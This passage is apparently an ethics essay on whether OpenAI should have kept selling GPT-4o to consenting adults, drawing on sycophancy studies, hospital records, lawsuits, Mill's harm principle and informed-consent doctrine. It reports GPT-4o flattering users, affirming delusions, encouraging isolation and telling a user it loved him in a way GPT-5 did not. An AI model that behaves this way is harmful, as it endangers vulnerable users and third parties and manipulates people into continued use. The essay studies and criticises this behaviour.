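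The reports are more useful as evidence of how harm might happen. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could spiral into false certainty.

Suppose someone gives a strange idea a 5% chance of being true and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds, so the person's confidence rises to about 63% after five agreements and about 93% after eight. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is no evidence that the idea is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a similar effect in an online experiment where participants tried to discover a hidden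 rule. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer.

So the mechanism is plausible, and many of the reports fit it. How often it produces a serious crisis is a separate matter.

### What hospital records add

Medical records avoid one weakness of the Human Line reports, because the patients did not come forward to complain about chatbots. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, according to the notes, or 13 per 100,000 patients over that period.

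The true number is probably higher, since a patient was counted only if a clinician asked or heard about a chatbot and wrote it down. There is no reason to expect Bergson and colleagues' figure, 0.013%, to agree with OpenAI's 0.07%, because theirs covers psychiatric patients over 40 months and OpenAI's covers all users in one week. Their claim that the two figures converge therefore seems mistaken.

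Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the notes after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. About 57% of the period fell after that date, so an even spread would have put only 16 cases there. But ChatGPT's audience was growing, and clinicians were hearing more about the problem. The notes mentioned ChatGPT in only 15 cases, and the later notes cover months when GPT-5 was the default. The timing is consistent with GPT-4o having been unusually harmful, but it would look much the same if all chatbots carried some risk and more people had started using them.

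### What trials have measured

A randomised trial can separate cause from coincidence, because chance decides who gets which treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is the largest relevant trial. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. Some had personal conversations, some had non-personal ones and others could talk about anything. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

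None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

The null result does not show that GPT-4o is harmless. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether chatbots make people lonelier than they would otherwise be, and it did not compare GPT-4o with a safer model. It was also far too small to detect rare, serious harms. If 50 in 100,000 people came to serious harm during the trial, the expected number of cases among 981 participants would be about 0.5. Researchers would need about 47,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. OpenAI, which already runs A/B tests on its users, is one of the few organisations that could run such a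 trial.

Smaller effects are easier to find. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (2026), people discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time, but did not make them more intellectually humble or more connected to friends and family, as support from humans typically does. The conversations also made dealing with other people seem like more work. This is a reason to be cautious about users' own accounts of what a flattering model did for them, although the study did not test whether GPT-4o was worse than its successors in this respect.

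### The people GPT-4o helped

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer from Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025. He also says it made his chronic pain easier to live with and led him to mend things with his parents, according to To Vima. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, said her AI companion had made her more confident and "more alive".

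These accounts should be treated the same way as the reports of harm. Estrella may well be alive because of that conversation. It is unknown whether another model would have done as well that night, or whether someone who died after talking to GPT-4o would have lived with another model. Reports of benefit may also be harder to collect, because a suicide leaves a death certificate, a grieving family and sometimes a lawsuit, while the only evidence of an averted suicide is the person's own account.

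Duchesne and Xu (2025) tried to collect such evidence in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*. In December 2025 they gathered 645 usable responses through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Of 362 users with a disability or health condition, 236 described GPT-4o as a significant or essential aid. Of 78 autistic users, 87% said they could communicate with it naturally, without having to "translate" themselves. The safety tests were not designed to measure this benefit.

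Respondents also rated their well-being and ability to function on a scale from 1 to 10. Those with a condition reported a rise of 4.1 points after they began using GPT-4o, and those without one reported a rise of 3.1. When the researchers followed up with 110 disabled users in February 2026, three quarters said their relationships with other people had improved while they had stable access to the model, and one person said theirs had worsened.

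Both authors disclose that they belong to the keep-4o movement and use GPT-4o as an aid. They recruited where GPT-4o's supporters gather and told people that the answers would support advocacy. Respondents rated their earlier lives from memory while campaigning to keep the model. The follow-up took place in the two weeks between the announcement of GPT-4o's retirement and its removal, when respondents had strong reason to stress its value. People the model had harmed were unlikely to take part.

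Duchesne and Xu also compare the benefit to that of antidepressants, but the comparison doesn't work. Their figure comes from a correlation among people who all used GPT-4o. Those who relied on it more reported more improvement, and reliance accounted for 8.4% of the variation in improvement. The antidepressant figures come from trials that compared the drug with a placebo. The GPT-4o figure has no such comparison group, so we can't tell from it how users would have fared without GPT-4o.

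The survey's results on substitutes come closest to the figure a defender needs. Nine in ten current users with a condition had tried to replace GPT-4o for their accessibility needs, and 95% of those who tried had found nothing adequate. This is only their opinion, but they are better placed than anyone else to judge whether a tool suits them. The survey is good evidence that a few hundred people found the model very useful and did not regard newer ones as equivalent. Like the Human Line reports, it has no denominator, so it cannot show how common such people were among GPT-4o's users.

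### How large could the excess be?

A rough calculation shows how wide the range still is. Suppose that in a given week 150 of every 100,000 GPT-4o users show signs of suicidal planning, the same proportion that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT as a whole. Suppose also that GPT-4o answers these people badly 20 percentage points more often than the alternative would. (A 52% reduction would produce a gap of this size if GPT-4o answered badly about 38% of the time.) The excess over a year is then

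150 × 0.20 × 52 = 1,560 bad answers per 100,000 users.

If one in 1,000 of these answers leads to serious harm that would not otherwise have happened, there would be about 1.6 such harms per 100,000 users a year. If one in 100 does, there would be about 16. Among 500,000 users, that would mean about 8 or 78 people seriously harmed a year. Only the first input comes from data, and those data describe a different group of users. The tests of replies are relevant to the second. No study has measured the third, the chance that a bad answer leads to harm, and the estimate rises in direct proportion to it.

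The benefits are just as uncertain. If GPT-4o prevented two more suicide attempts per 100,000 users each year than its replacement would have, that would outweigh the lower estimate of harm but offset little of the higher one. Because GPT-4o was worse at recognising crises, it seems more likely than not that the later GPT-5 models would have prevented more attempts overall. Someone like Estrella might still have confided in GPT-4o but not in a model that seemed colder.

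The average also does not show how the risk is spread across users. If an excess of 16 per 100,000 fell evenly on all users, each would face an added risk of about 1 in 6,000 a year. If it fell entirely on the most vulnerable 1%, their added risk would be about 1 in 60 a year, and everyone else would have none.

The limited evidence suggests that some people are at greater risk than others, but that the risk is hard to predict from a person's history. In the Vanderbilt records, 24 of the 28 patients had previously received outpatient psychiatric treatment, but for 17 of them this was a first psychotic episode. Among people who reported their own experience to the Human Line Project, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis and only 8% a psychotic disorder. Many of those at risk may therefore have had some history of mental illness, but not one that would have led them or OpenAI to expect psychosis.

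## Does an adult's choice justify the sale?

Suppose GPT-4o really did more harm than the models that replaced it. Its defenders could still say that adults may take risks with their own lives. As an argument for selling a riskier version, this has several parts:

1. Adults may take risks that fall only on themselves.
2. So nobody should stop them from using a riskier chatbot.
3. So a company may sell it to them.
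4. So a company that already sells it should carry on.

Someone can accept one line and reject the next. The whole argument also assumes that the chatbot endangers nobody except its user.

### The unsafe bridge

The classic defence of an adult's right to take risks is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's harm principle holds that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to force them. Mill applied the principle to the pressure of public opinion as well as to the law, and excluded children from it.

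Later in the book, Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may seize them and turn them back, because the person does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge only might collapse, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly.

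Philosophers use the bridge example to separate two views. Soft paternalism allows interference only with choices that are not sufficiently informed or voluntary. Hard paternalism sometimes allows it even when the person knows what they are doing. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), the walker speaks only Japanese and cannot understand the warning. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it was clear that he knew about the damage and then let him go, even to his death, while a hard paternalist might still hold him back.

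GPT-4o was dangerous, but most people used it safely, so Mill's rule about unsafe bridges calls for a warning. Mill similarly allows the law to require labels on poisons, since "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. OpenAI does not seem to have given subscribers such a warning when it restored their access to the model in August 2025. One can therefore object to that arrangement without appealing to hard paternalism.

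The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose position in *Harm to Self* (1986) was close to Mill's, thought the law should not interfere with a choice that was "voluntary enough". Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) describes Feinberg's test. Pressure from others, a mistake about an important fact, an unsuitable emotional state, bad reasoning or haste can each make a choice less voluntary. The choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse.

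GPT-4o's possible harms included death, though the risk of death was small for most users. If using a model adds a 1 in 60 risk of serious harm each year, that might call for quite different standards than an added risk of 1 in 6,000. Nobody can yet tell subscribers which figure is closer to their own risk.

Feinberg's test also applies to a choice at the time it is made, so later regret does not count against it. A young smoker who understands the risks has chosen voluntarily, even if they wish at sixty that someone had stopped them. Likewise, a former user's regret about using GPT-4o does not show that OpenAI should have overruled them. They would need to show that something was wrong with the choice when they made it.

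Unlike the walker on the bridge, who decides once and with a clear head, a chatbot user decides again with each message, and the conversation may affect their judgement. Someone can be fit to choose GPT-4o in August and unfit by October. A soft paternalist therefore has some reason to support the router, which intervened when a conversation showed signs of trouble and otherwise left the user's choice alone. But a soft paternalist would also want the interference to stop once the user showed that they understood the risk and were thinking clearly, and OpenAI provided no way to show this.

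### Treating adults like adults

In September 2025 OpenAI said its staff used the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" internally. It said this meant extending freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". For example, ChatGPT would not flirt much or give instructions for suicide by default, but if an adult asked, it should flirt or help write a story in which a character kills himself.

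Altman repeated the principle in October while defending the plan to allow erotica, writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Futurism quotes two exceptions he kept. OpenAI would still forbid uses that harmed other people, and it would treat users in a mental health crisis "very different from users who are not".

With those exceptions, Altman's position is close to Mill's and much narrower than the slogan suggests. It permits OpenAI to sell GPT-4o to an adult only if that adult is not in crisis and no one else is at risk, so OpenAI has to check both.

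The free-speech group FIRE goes further in *The case for treating adults as adults*, which responds to lawsuits by adults who say long conversations with ChatGPT caused delusions and other distress. If the suits succeed, FIRE argues, companies will have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, and every adult will get a chatbot designed for someone on suicide watch. FIRE regards a chatbot as an expressive tool, like the printing press, because a person decides what to ask and what to do with the answer, and it proposes more speech as the remedy for false or misleading ideas. American courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of rap lyrics or televised violence.

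The worry about treating every adult as if they were on suicide watch is serious. If 99 adults in 100 can use a model safely, designing it for the one who can't makes it worse for the other 99. That is a good argument for giving the two groups different versions, if anyone can tell them apart.

The comparison with lyrics and broadcasts is weaker. Critics can hear the same song as every other listener, but a chatbot composes its answer for one person, often after months of learning what that person believes, and usually nobody else sees it. More speech is not much of a remedy when the only other speaker is agreeing with the user. FIRE also directs its case at courts and governments, and nothing in it implies that OpenAI would be wrong to withdraw a model voluntarily. A company that decides for itself what its chatbot will produce is arguably using the freedom FIRE wants to protect.

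### The case for overruling an informed choice

The philosopher Sarah Conly argues against Mill in *Against Autonomy* (2012). Suppose the person next to you is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and won't believe your warning. You would grab their arm. Conly argues that many ordinary bad choices are similar. People want to be healthy and solvent but reason badly about how to get there, and in her view, respecting their decisions means leaving them to suffer for their mistakes.

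Mill would inform people of the risks. Conly replies that information often fails, because people can know a fact without appreciating it. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet "sort of" knows the danger but does not vividly imagine life after a head injury. When Conly was writing, about 20% of American adults still smoked after decades of public education, though most smokers wished they had never started. Conly would make cigarettes illegal. She judges a restriction by whether it gives people more than it takes away, counting the psychological and social harm of interfering.

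If his mother's complaint is accurate, Austin Gordon carried on despite already knowing what a warning would have told him, which is the kind of case Conly has in mind.

Even so, Conly's argument does not yet apply to GPT-4o. It depends on people failing to get what they themselves want, which smokers say is true of them. There is no comparable evidence about GPT-4o's users. Some presumably wanted a wider social life and got a chatbot habit. Others may have known the trade-off and preferred the chatbot, which is a judgement about what matters in life and hard to call a factual error. Conly's test also needs figures for harm and benefit, which nobody has published. It would support withdrawing the model from everyone only if the estimated harm were high enough.

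*Against Paternalism*, an essay published by Libertarianism.org, argues that throwing away a smoker's cigarettes over his protests does not respect him, even if he wants to quit. It adds that although Conly wants to ban the manufacture of cigarettes and leave smokers alone, the state would almost inevitably end up punishing smokers. This second objection has little force here because people can't make GPT-4o at home, so there are no users left to punish once OpenAI switches it off.

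Philosophers disagree about whether the amount of force matters. Feinberg held that a person's authority over their own life is all or nothing, so the state may not override it even when the harm is great and the interference trivial, as Malm (2005) explains. Arneson calls this absolutism fanaticism. A seat-belt law restricts freedom far less than a compulsory religion does, and if a restriction is slight enough and the person's life is at stake, the restriction is justified.

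Arneson's reply is persuasive only where the interference is slight. Moving one dangerous conversation to another model for a few messages is plausibly a slight interference. Removing GPT-4o altogether did little harm to most subscribers, but some of the disabled users in Duchesne and Xu's survey said they had found no adequate substitute, and for them the loss was considerable.

### The buyer's liberty and the seller's

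The company that sells a model needs a separate justification from the person who uses it, because Mill does not give sellers the same protection as buyers. "Trade is a social act," he writes, so selling to the public falls within society's control. A ban on selling opium or poison may still be wrong, but only because of the loss to the person who wanted to buy. On this view, OpenAI had no liberty of its own at stake in selling GPT-4o and could appeal only to its customers' liberty.

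A regulation can be paternalistic even if it restricts only the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers who knowingly accept the harm. The encyclopedia calls this "impure" paternalism.

Mill next asks whether people may encourage what others are free to do. He generally thinks they may, because if an act is permissible, so is advising someone to do it. He hesitates over people who profit from the advice, such as the owner of a gambling house. He reports one argument that such choices should be as free as possible from "the arts of persons who stimulate their inclinations" for gain. He finds considerable force in this argument but declines to say whether it justifies punishing the owner and not the gambler.

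Mill is more definite about alcohol. Dealers profit when people drink too much, and he calls their interest in promoting intemperance "a real evil". He thinks it justifies restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise violate liberty, but not prohibition, since people who drink sensibly need someone to buy from.

In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Mike Elgan (2026) argues that OpenAI profits from excess in the same way, because a user who is in love with a chatbot will not switch to a rival. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version for teenagers that is not allowed to suggest that it is conscious or has personal feelings for the user. Elgan takes this as proof that the company knows how to remove the features that cause attachment and leaves them in for adults because adults pay.

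That is an inference about motive, and adults may simply want things that are unsuitable for a 14-year-old. The comparison with a publican is also imperfect, because a pub earns more from every extra drink, whereas a subscriber on a flat fee uses more computing with every extra hour without paying OpenAI more. But OpenAI earns more when customers stay subscribed, and attachment gives them a very good reason to stay. Its managers had released the April 2025 update after tests in which users came back more often.

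Unlike a bottle of gin, GPT-4o could also argue for its own continued use. According to the complaint by Gordon's mother, it told him that it loved him in a way GPT-5 did not. If a human salesman had said that about a rival product to a lonely customer, few people would call the next month's payment simply a free choice. Mill's reasoning therefore supports conditions on how a company sells such a model, including limits on what the model may say to keep a customer, more than it supports a ban.

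Mill would also have rejected the price as a safety measure. He accepted taxing alcohol for revenue, but he thought a tax meant only to make it harder to get banned it for people who could not afford the higher price and penalized everyone else who bought it. OpenAI never presented the subscription fee as protection, and anyone who does has to explain why a risk that is unacceptable for free users is acceptable for those who pay $20 a month.

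### Is anyone entitled to a particular model?

Many campaigners wanted OpenAI to keep running GPT-4o, and nearly 6,000 people signed one petition asking for this, Nolan reported. But being free to use something is different from having a right to be supplied with it. My neighbour's freedom to smoke means that I may not take his cigarette away, but it does not oblige a tobacco company to keep making his favourite brand.

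Withdrawing a model may not count as paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, solely for their own good. It gives the example of a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is unclear whether the father interfered with the child's liberty. Subscribers to GPT-4o were in a similar position once their paid month ended. And if OpenAI withdrew the model mainly because few people used it, as it said, the decision was an ordinary commercial one.

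Mill trusted free trade because buyers who disliked one seller could buy from another. Users of the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had no such option because nobody else could sell it. This strengthens their case for decent notice and help in moving to another product. It hardly shows that a company must maintain a product indefinitely, especially one it believes is hurting some customers.

Users had a stronger case where OpenAI had made a promise. Altman had said there would be "plenty of notice" before any removal, but users got fifteen days' notice. Users also told Nolan that the company was moving their messages to GPT-5 "without consent or notification". A customer who selects one model and receives an answer from another has a fair complaint about honesty, however good or bad the selected model is.

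### People who never agreed

Consent covers only the person who gives it. A subscriber can accept a risk to their own mind, but they can't accept a risk to their mother or former partner on that person's behalf.

In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the claims of her estate, which is suing both companies. The estate alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother was watching him and agreed that she had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. Videos he posted online show the chatbot assuring him that he was not mentally ill. The public chats contain nothing about killing her, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. Adams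 had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and did not address the substance of the claims.

GPT-4o was still the default when most of those conversations took place, so we can't learn anything about the paywall from the killing. A second case overlaps with the paywall. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco in April, concerns a 53-year-old entrepreneur who subscribed to ChatGPT Pro. Doe, his former girlfriend, alleges that GPT-4o convinced him he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him to see a professional, he replied that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity".

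He then used it to write dozens of psychologist-style reports on her character, according to the complaint. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, colleagues and clients. On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal. The next day it restored the account and apologised. Doe reported him to OpenAI in November. It replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. The threats became death threats. Police arrested him in January, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats.

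Doe does not have his chat logs, so her lawyers reconstructed the conversations from the reports he sent her, his descriptions and emails he copied to her. The claims about GPT-4o's responses and the reasons for them are therefore partly inference. OpenAI told Bloomberg Government that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts (*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026).

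If the allegations are true, the paywall did not protect Doe. Her stalker was paying for the most expensive individual plan, and OpenAI knew who he was. The harm principle does not protect his conduct, because he was hurting someone else.

That still does not settle what should happen to the other subscribers. Mill warns that harm to others can justify interference but does not always do so. Cars and alcohol kill bystanders every year, and most countries allow both. Two lawsuits cannot show that GPT-4o made violence more common than a safer model would have, just as a list of delusions cannot show how many the model caused.

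Mill would clearly allow a restriction on the individual. He thought the law should not concern itself with ordinary drunkenness, but that someone once convicted of violence while drunk could be put under a special ban on drinking. OpenAI can similarly restrict an individual account. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Doe's central allegation is that OpenAI did know in her case, because its own system had flagged the man and she had written to the company herself. Courts will decide what the law required. Morally, a company that learns that a particular customer is using its product against a particular person can no longer excuse itself by saying it was respecting his choices.

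### Charging for Grok's images

In January 2026, some users asked Grok's image tool for images that harmed other people, whereas with GPT-4o, harm to others was a side effect. On X, the social network through which many people use Grok, these users posted photographs of women and asked the chatbot to undress them.

On 9 January Grok began showing non-subscribers a message that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", with a link to the sign-up page. Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* (2026) reports that Grok stopped making images for free in its public replies on X, but that The Verge found any X user could still reach the editing tools.

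A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change was "not a solution" and was "insulting to victims of misogyny and sexual violence". TechSpot quotes a longer version of the statement, in which the spokesperson also said the change proved X could "move swiftly when it wants to do so" and promised support for any action by the media regulator, Ofcom.

The number of explicit images did fall noticeably. Charging for something usually reduces demand, and paying customers are easier to trace. Musk had said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. But tracing someone helps only after the image exists. A subscriber's payment does not help the woman whose picture he altered, and xAI now earns money from his account. A seller should try to prevent acts that wrong someone else, whether or not the customer pays.

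### Vetting instead of a price

Some dangerous capabilities also have important legitimate uses, which refusing everyone would block. For example, security teams need to find flaws in software to repair them, though criminals look for the same flaws to break in. Anthropic separates customers by purpose. Anyone can use Fable, with its safeguards, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement when it announced version 5.2 of both in November 2026.

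Mill proposed something similar for poisons, which people bought for useful purposes as well as for murder. The seller would record the buyer's name and address, the date, the exact type and quantity of poison, and the buyer's stated purpose. Sometimes a witness would have to be present. Mill thought this would hardly trouble an honest buyer but would make it much harder to misuse the poison undetected. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because getting one would be expensive and sometimes impossible for honest buyers. Anthropic reduces that burden by giving everyone else the same model with safeguards.

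A price sorts people by how much they want something and what they can afford. That is the wrong test for a dangerous tool, since a criminal who expects to steal a million dollars will pay $200. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people want access and 10 of them mean harm. If a high price admits 30% of the honest applicants and 80% of the malicious ones, 297 honest people and 8 malicious ones get in, and the malicious share rises from 1% to 2.6%. A price can therefore reduce the number of dangerous users while making the remaining group more dangerous on average. If vetting instead admits 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones, 891 honest people and one malicious one get in, a malicious share of about 0.1%.

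Vetting works best when the seller can check what applicants say. A hospital laboratory or a bank's security team has an address, a record of past work and a reputation to lose, and there are few enough such applicants for a person to review each one. Approved organisations can still employ a dishonest person or lose control of an account, so the seller has to keep monitoring them after approval.

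A stated purpose is much less informative when the danger comes from the user's own beliefs. The man in Edelson PC's complaint told OpenAI that his report on Doe was "AI scientific research" and apparently believed it, so he could easily have filled in an application.

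## Can a user give informed consent to a riskier chatbot?

An adult's choice can justify selling them a riskier chatbot only if they understand the risk and are in a fit state to accept it. Doctors, judges and philosophers have spent decades working out what this requires of patients. The resulting doctrine of informed consent is the most developed standard available for judging whether a user who ticks a box has validly consented.

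### The medical doctrine

The phrase "informed consent" entered American law in 1957, when a California appeals court considered the case of Martin Salgo, who had lost the use of his legs after doctors injected dye into his aorta to X-ray it. The court held that doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs to make an intelligent decision, but it left them some discretion over how to discuss the risks.

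The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set a stricter rule in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In 1959, William Spence had operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied, "not anymore than any other operation". A day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that about 1% of such operations could lead to paralysis, but he thought it bad practice to tell patients because it might frighten them out of surgery they needed. The court ordered a new trial. It held that a doctor must disclose the options and their dangers, and that the profession's customs do not determine how much must be disclosed.

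A doctor only has to disclose material risks. Under the Canterbury test, quoted in the later case *Flannery v. President of Georgetown College*, a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it in deciding. For consent to be valid, the patient must also understand the information, choose voluntarily and have the capacity to decide.

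*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of informed consent. In "autonomous authorization", a person understands a proposal and deliberately permits it, without being controlled by others. In "effective consent", a person satisfies an institution's rules, for instance by signing the right form. People often confuse the two. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent*, polls found that most American physicians took informed consent to mean a signed form or a disclosure. A ticked box could give OpenAI effective consent under rules it wrote itself, but it would not show that the user had autonomously authorized anything.

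A doctor's legal duties may not apply to OpenAI. A surgeon cuts into the patient, whereas OpenAI supplies a product that the customer operates, and motorbike sellers don't obtain informed consent from buyers. The D.C. Circuit also based the doctor's duty partly on the patient's trust and dependence, which it contrasted with ordinary commercial dealings. But a company that defends a riskier version by saying its customers agreed to it is relying on their consent, whatever the law requires, so it matters whether that consent was informed.

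### What a notice could contain

A notice for GPT-4o, written in autumn 2025, might have read as follows. The blanks mark figures that OpenAI has not published or that nobody has.

> GPT-4o is an older model. You can use GPT-5 instead at no extra cost. GPT-4o is more likely to agree with you when you are wrong. It is also more likely to give a bad answer to someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. In our tests of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, GPT-4o gave a bad answer ____% of the time and GPT-5 ____%. For every 100,000 adults who use GPT-4o for a year instead of GPT-5, we estimate that ____ more will attempt suicide and ____ more will have a psychotic episode. People who ____ are at higher risk, but both can happen to people with no history of mental illness. Some people find that GPT-4o suits them better. We estimate that ____ in 100 are better off with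 it. GPT-4o may reassure you about these risks, but it is not a reliable guide to whether you should keep using it.

OpenAI could presumably fill the first two blanks from its files, since it reported a 52% reduction and must have had the underlying rates. The other four would need research that nobody has published.

A user can consent even when figures are missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that ethicists generally accept that people can consent to a treatment whose side effects science has not yet discovered. So OpenAI could have written "we don't know" in the blanks. But that answer is acceptable only for things the company could not reasonably have found out. A company that has its users' conversations and already runs experiments on those users has less excuse for not knowing than researchers testing a new drug.

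The extra risk from GPT-4o is probably material, though a defender of OpenAI might say it is too small. The higher of the two rough estimates given earlier, 16 extra serious harms per 100,000 users a year, is about a sixtieth of the 1% in Canterbury's case. But Canterbury's alternative was to live with an untreated back problem, while a GPT-4o user could avoid much of the extra risk by choosing another model from a menu. A reasonable person would probably want to hear about even a small risk of death if it were that easy to avoid.

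### Would anyone read it?

People hardly ever read online terms. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) had 543 people, mostly students, sign up for a social network that did not exist. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and another covered sharing their data with employers and the National Security Agency. Ninety-three percent of participants agreed to the terms, and 98% failed to notice these clauses.

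These experiments used long legal documents, while the notice above takes under a minute to read. They show that OpenAI could not rely on a paragraph deep in its terms of use, but they are weaker evidence against relying on a short notice shown on a separate screen.

People can also read a warning without understanding it. Even in medical trials, where a researcher explains the study, many participants overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks. Some experiences may also change what people know or care about so much that they cannot tell in advance what those experiences will be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses these as "transformative experiences". The usual example is becoming a parent, and forming a close attachment to a chatbot might be another.

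Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when the person doesn't understand what they are agreeing to. Some hold that it is still valid if the person had a fair opportunity to learn the facts and ignored it. Others think it can be valid if the person knows their understanding is poor and decides to go ahead anyway. Both views are reasonable for an adult who skips a clear, short notice, but neither excuses a company that hides the facts where it knows nobody will look. Doctors who discover that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk are supposed to explain it again, and a company can easily check whether its customers have understood by asking them.

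### Can someone who is attached to a model refuse it?

In *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, the philosopher Edmund Henden defends a definition by which a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because they believe they have no acceptable alternative. By this definition, someone who hands over money at gunpoint does not do so voluntarily, even if the robbery turns out to be a prank.

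Some of GPT-4o's admirers describe themselves in similar terms. *Allow adults to be vulnerable*, a December 2025 petition that seems to have attracted only one signature, says that people with anxiety, trauma or overwhelming lives rely on a stable chatbot to get through the day. Many of the disabled users in Duchesne and Xu's survey also saw no substitute for the model. Under Henden's definition, the people who say they need the model most may be the least able to consent to using it.

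Having only one acceptable option can't be enough to invalidate a choice, so it would be an odd reason to refuse users a riskier chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rich patient who will die without a drug that has very unpleasant side effects. The patient has no decent alternative, yet nobody thinks the doctor must withhold the drug on the grounds that the patient's consent isn't voluntary.

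A narrower proposal in the same entry is that consent fails when the offer itself has unfairly reduced the person's options. This seems to me the better test for a chatbot, because it depends on how the user came to have so few alternatives.

For someone whom illness had kept at home for years before GPT-4o existed, the model added an option. The case is different for a user who had friends and gradually stopped seeing them while a chatbot told him that nobody else understood him. According to the complaint quoted by Futurism, Austin Gordon asked ChatGPT in April 2025 whether it now knew him better than any other being on the planet, and it replied, "Damn right." A seller whose product helps to isolate a customer can't then treat the customer's dependence as a free choice.

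OpenAI would struggle to tell these two users apart, but it can make it easier for both to refuse the riskier model by offering a good substitute. Its effort to make GPT-5 warmer may therefore have done more to make consent voluntary than a warning would have.

### Who is fit to decide?

Doctors judge a patient's capacity to consent by four abilities. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) sets them out with sample questions. The table's last column applies them to a chatbot.

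| Ability | What a doctor might ask | A chatbot user who may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating a choice | What have you decided? | Someone so distressed that they reverse the decision every few minutes |
| Understanding the information | Can you explain the risks and alternatives in your own words? | Someone too confused or short of sleep to follow the notice |
| Appreciating how it applies to them | What do you believe is wrong with your health? | Someone who knows that chatbots can feed delusions but is certain his own discovery is real |
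| Reasoning about the options | What makes this option better than that one? | Someone in a manic state whose thoughts race too fast to compare the two models |

A patient may reason well and still make a choice that others find foolish, so a user's preference for GPT-4o despite the risk is not evidence that the user lacks the capacity to consent.

Appreciation is the ability most at risk here, and a tick box cannot test it. Appelbaum names delusions and extreme denial as the most common reasons people lack it. The man in Edelson PC's complaint, who thought ChatGPT had certified his sanity, could probably have repeated every line of a warning about delusions without thinking it applied to him.

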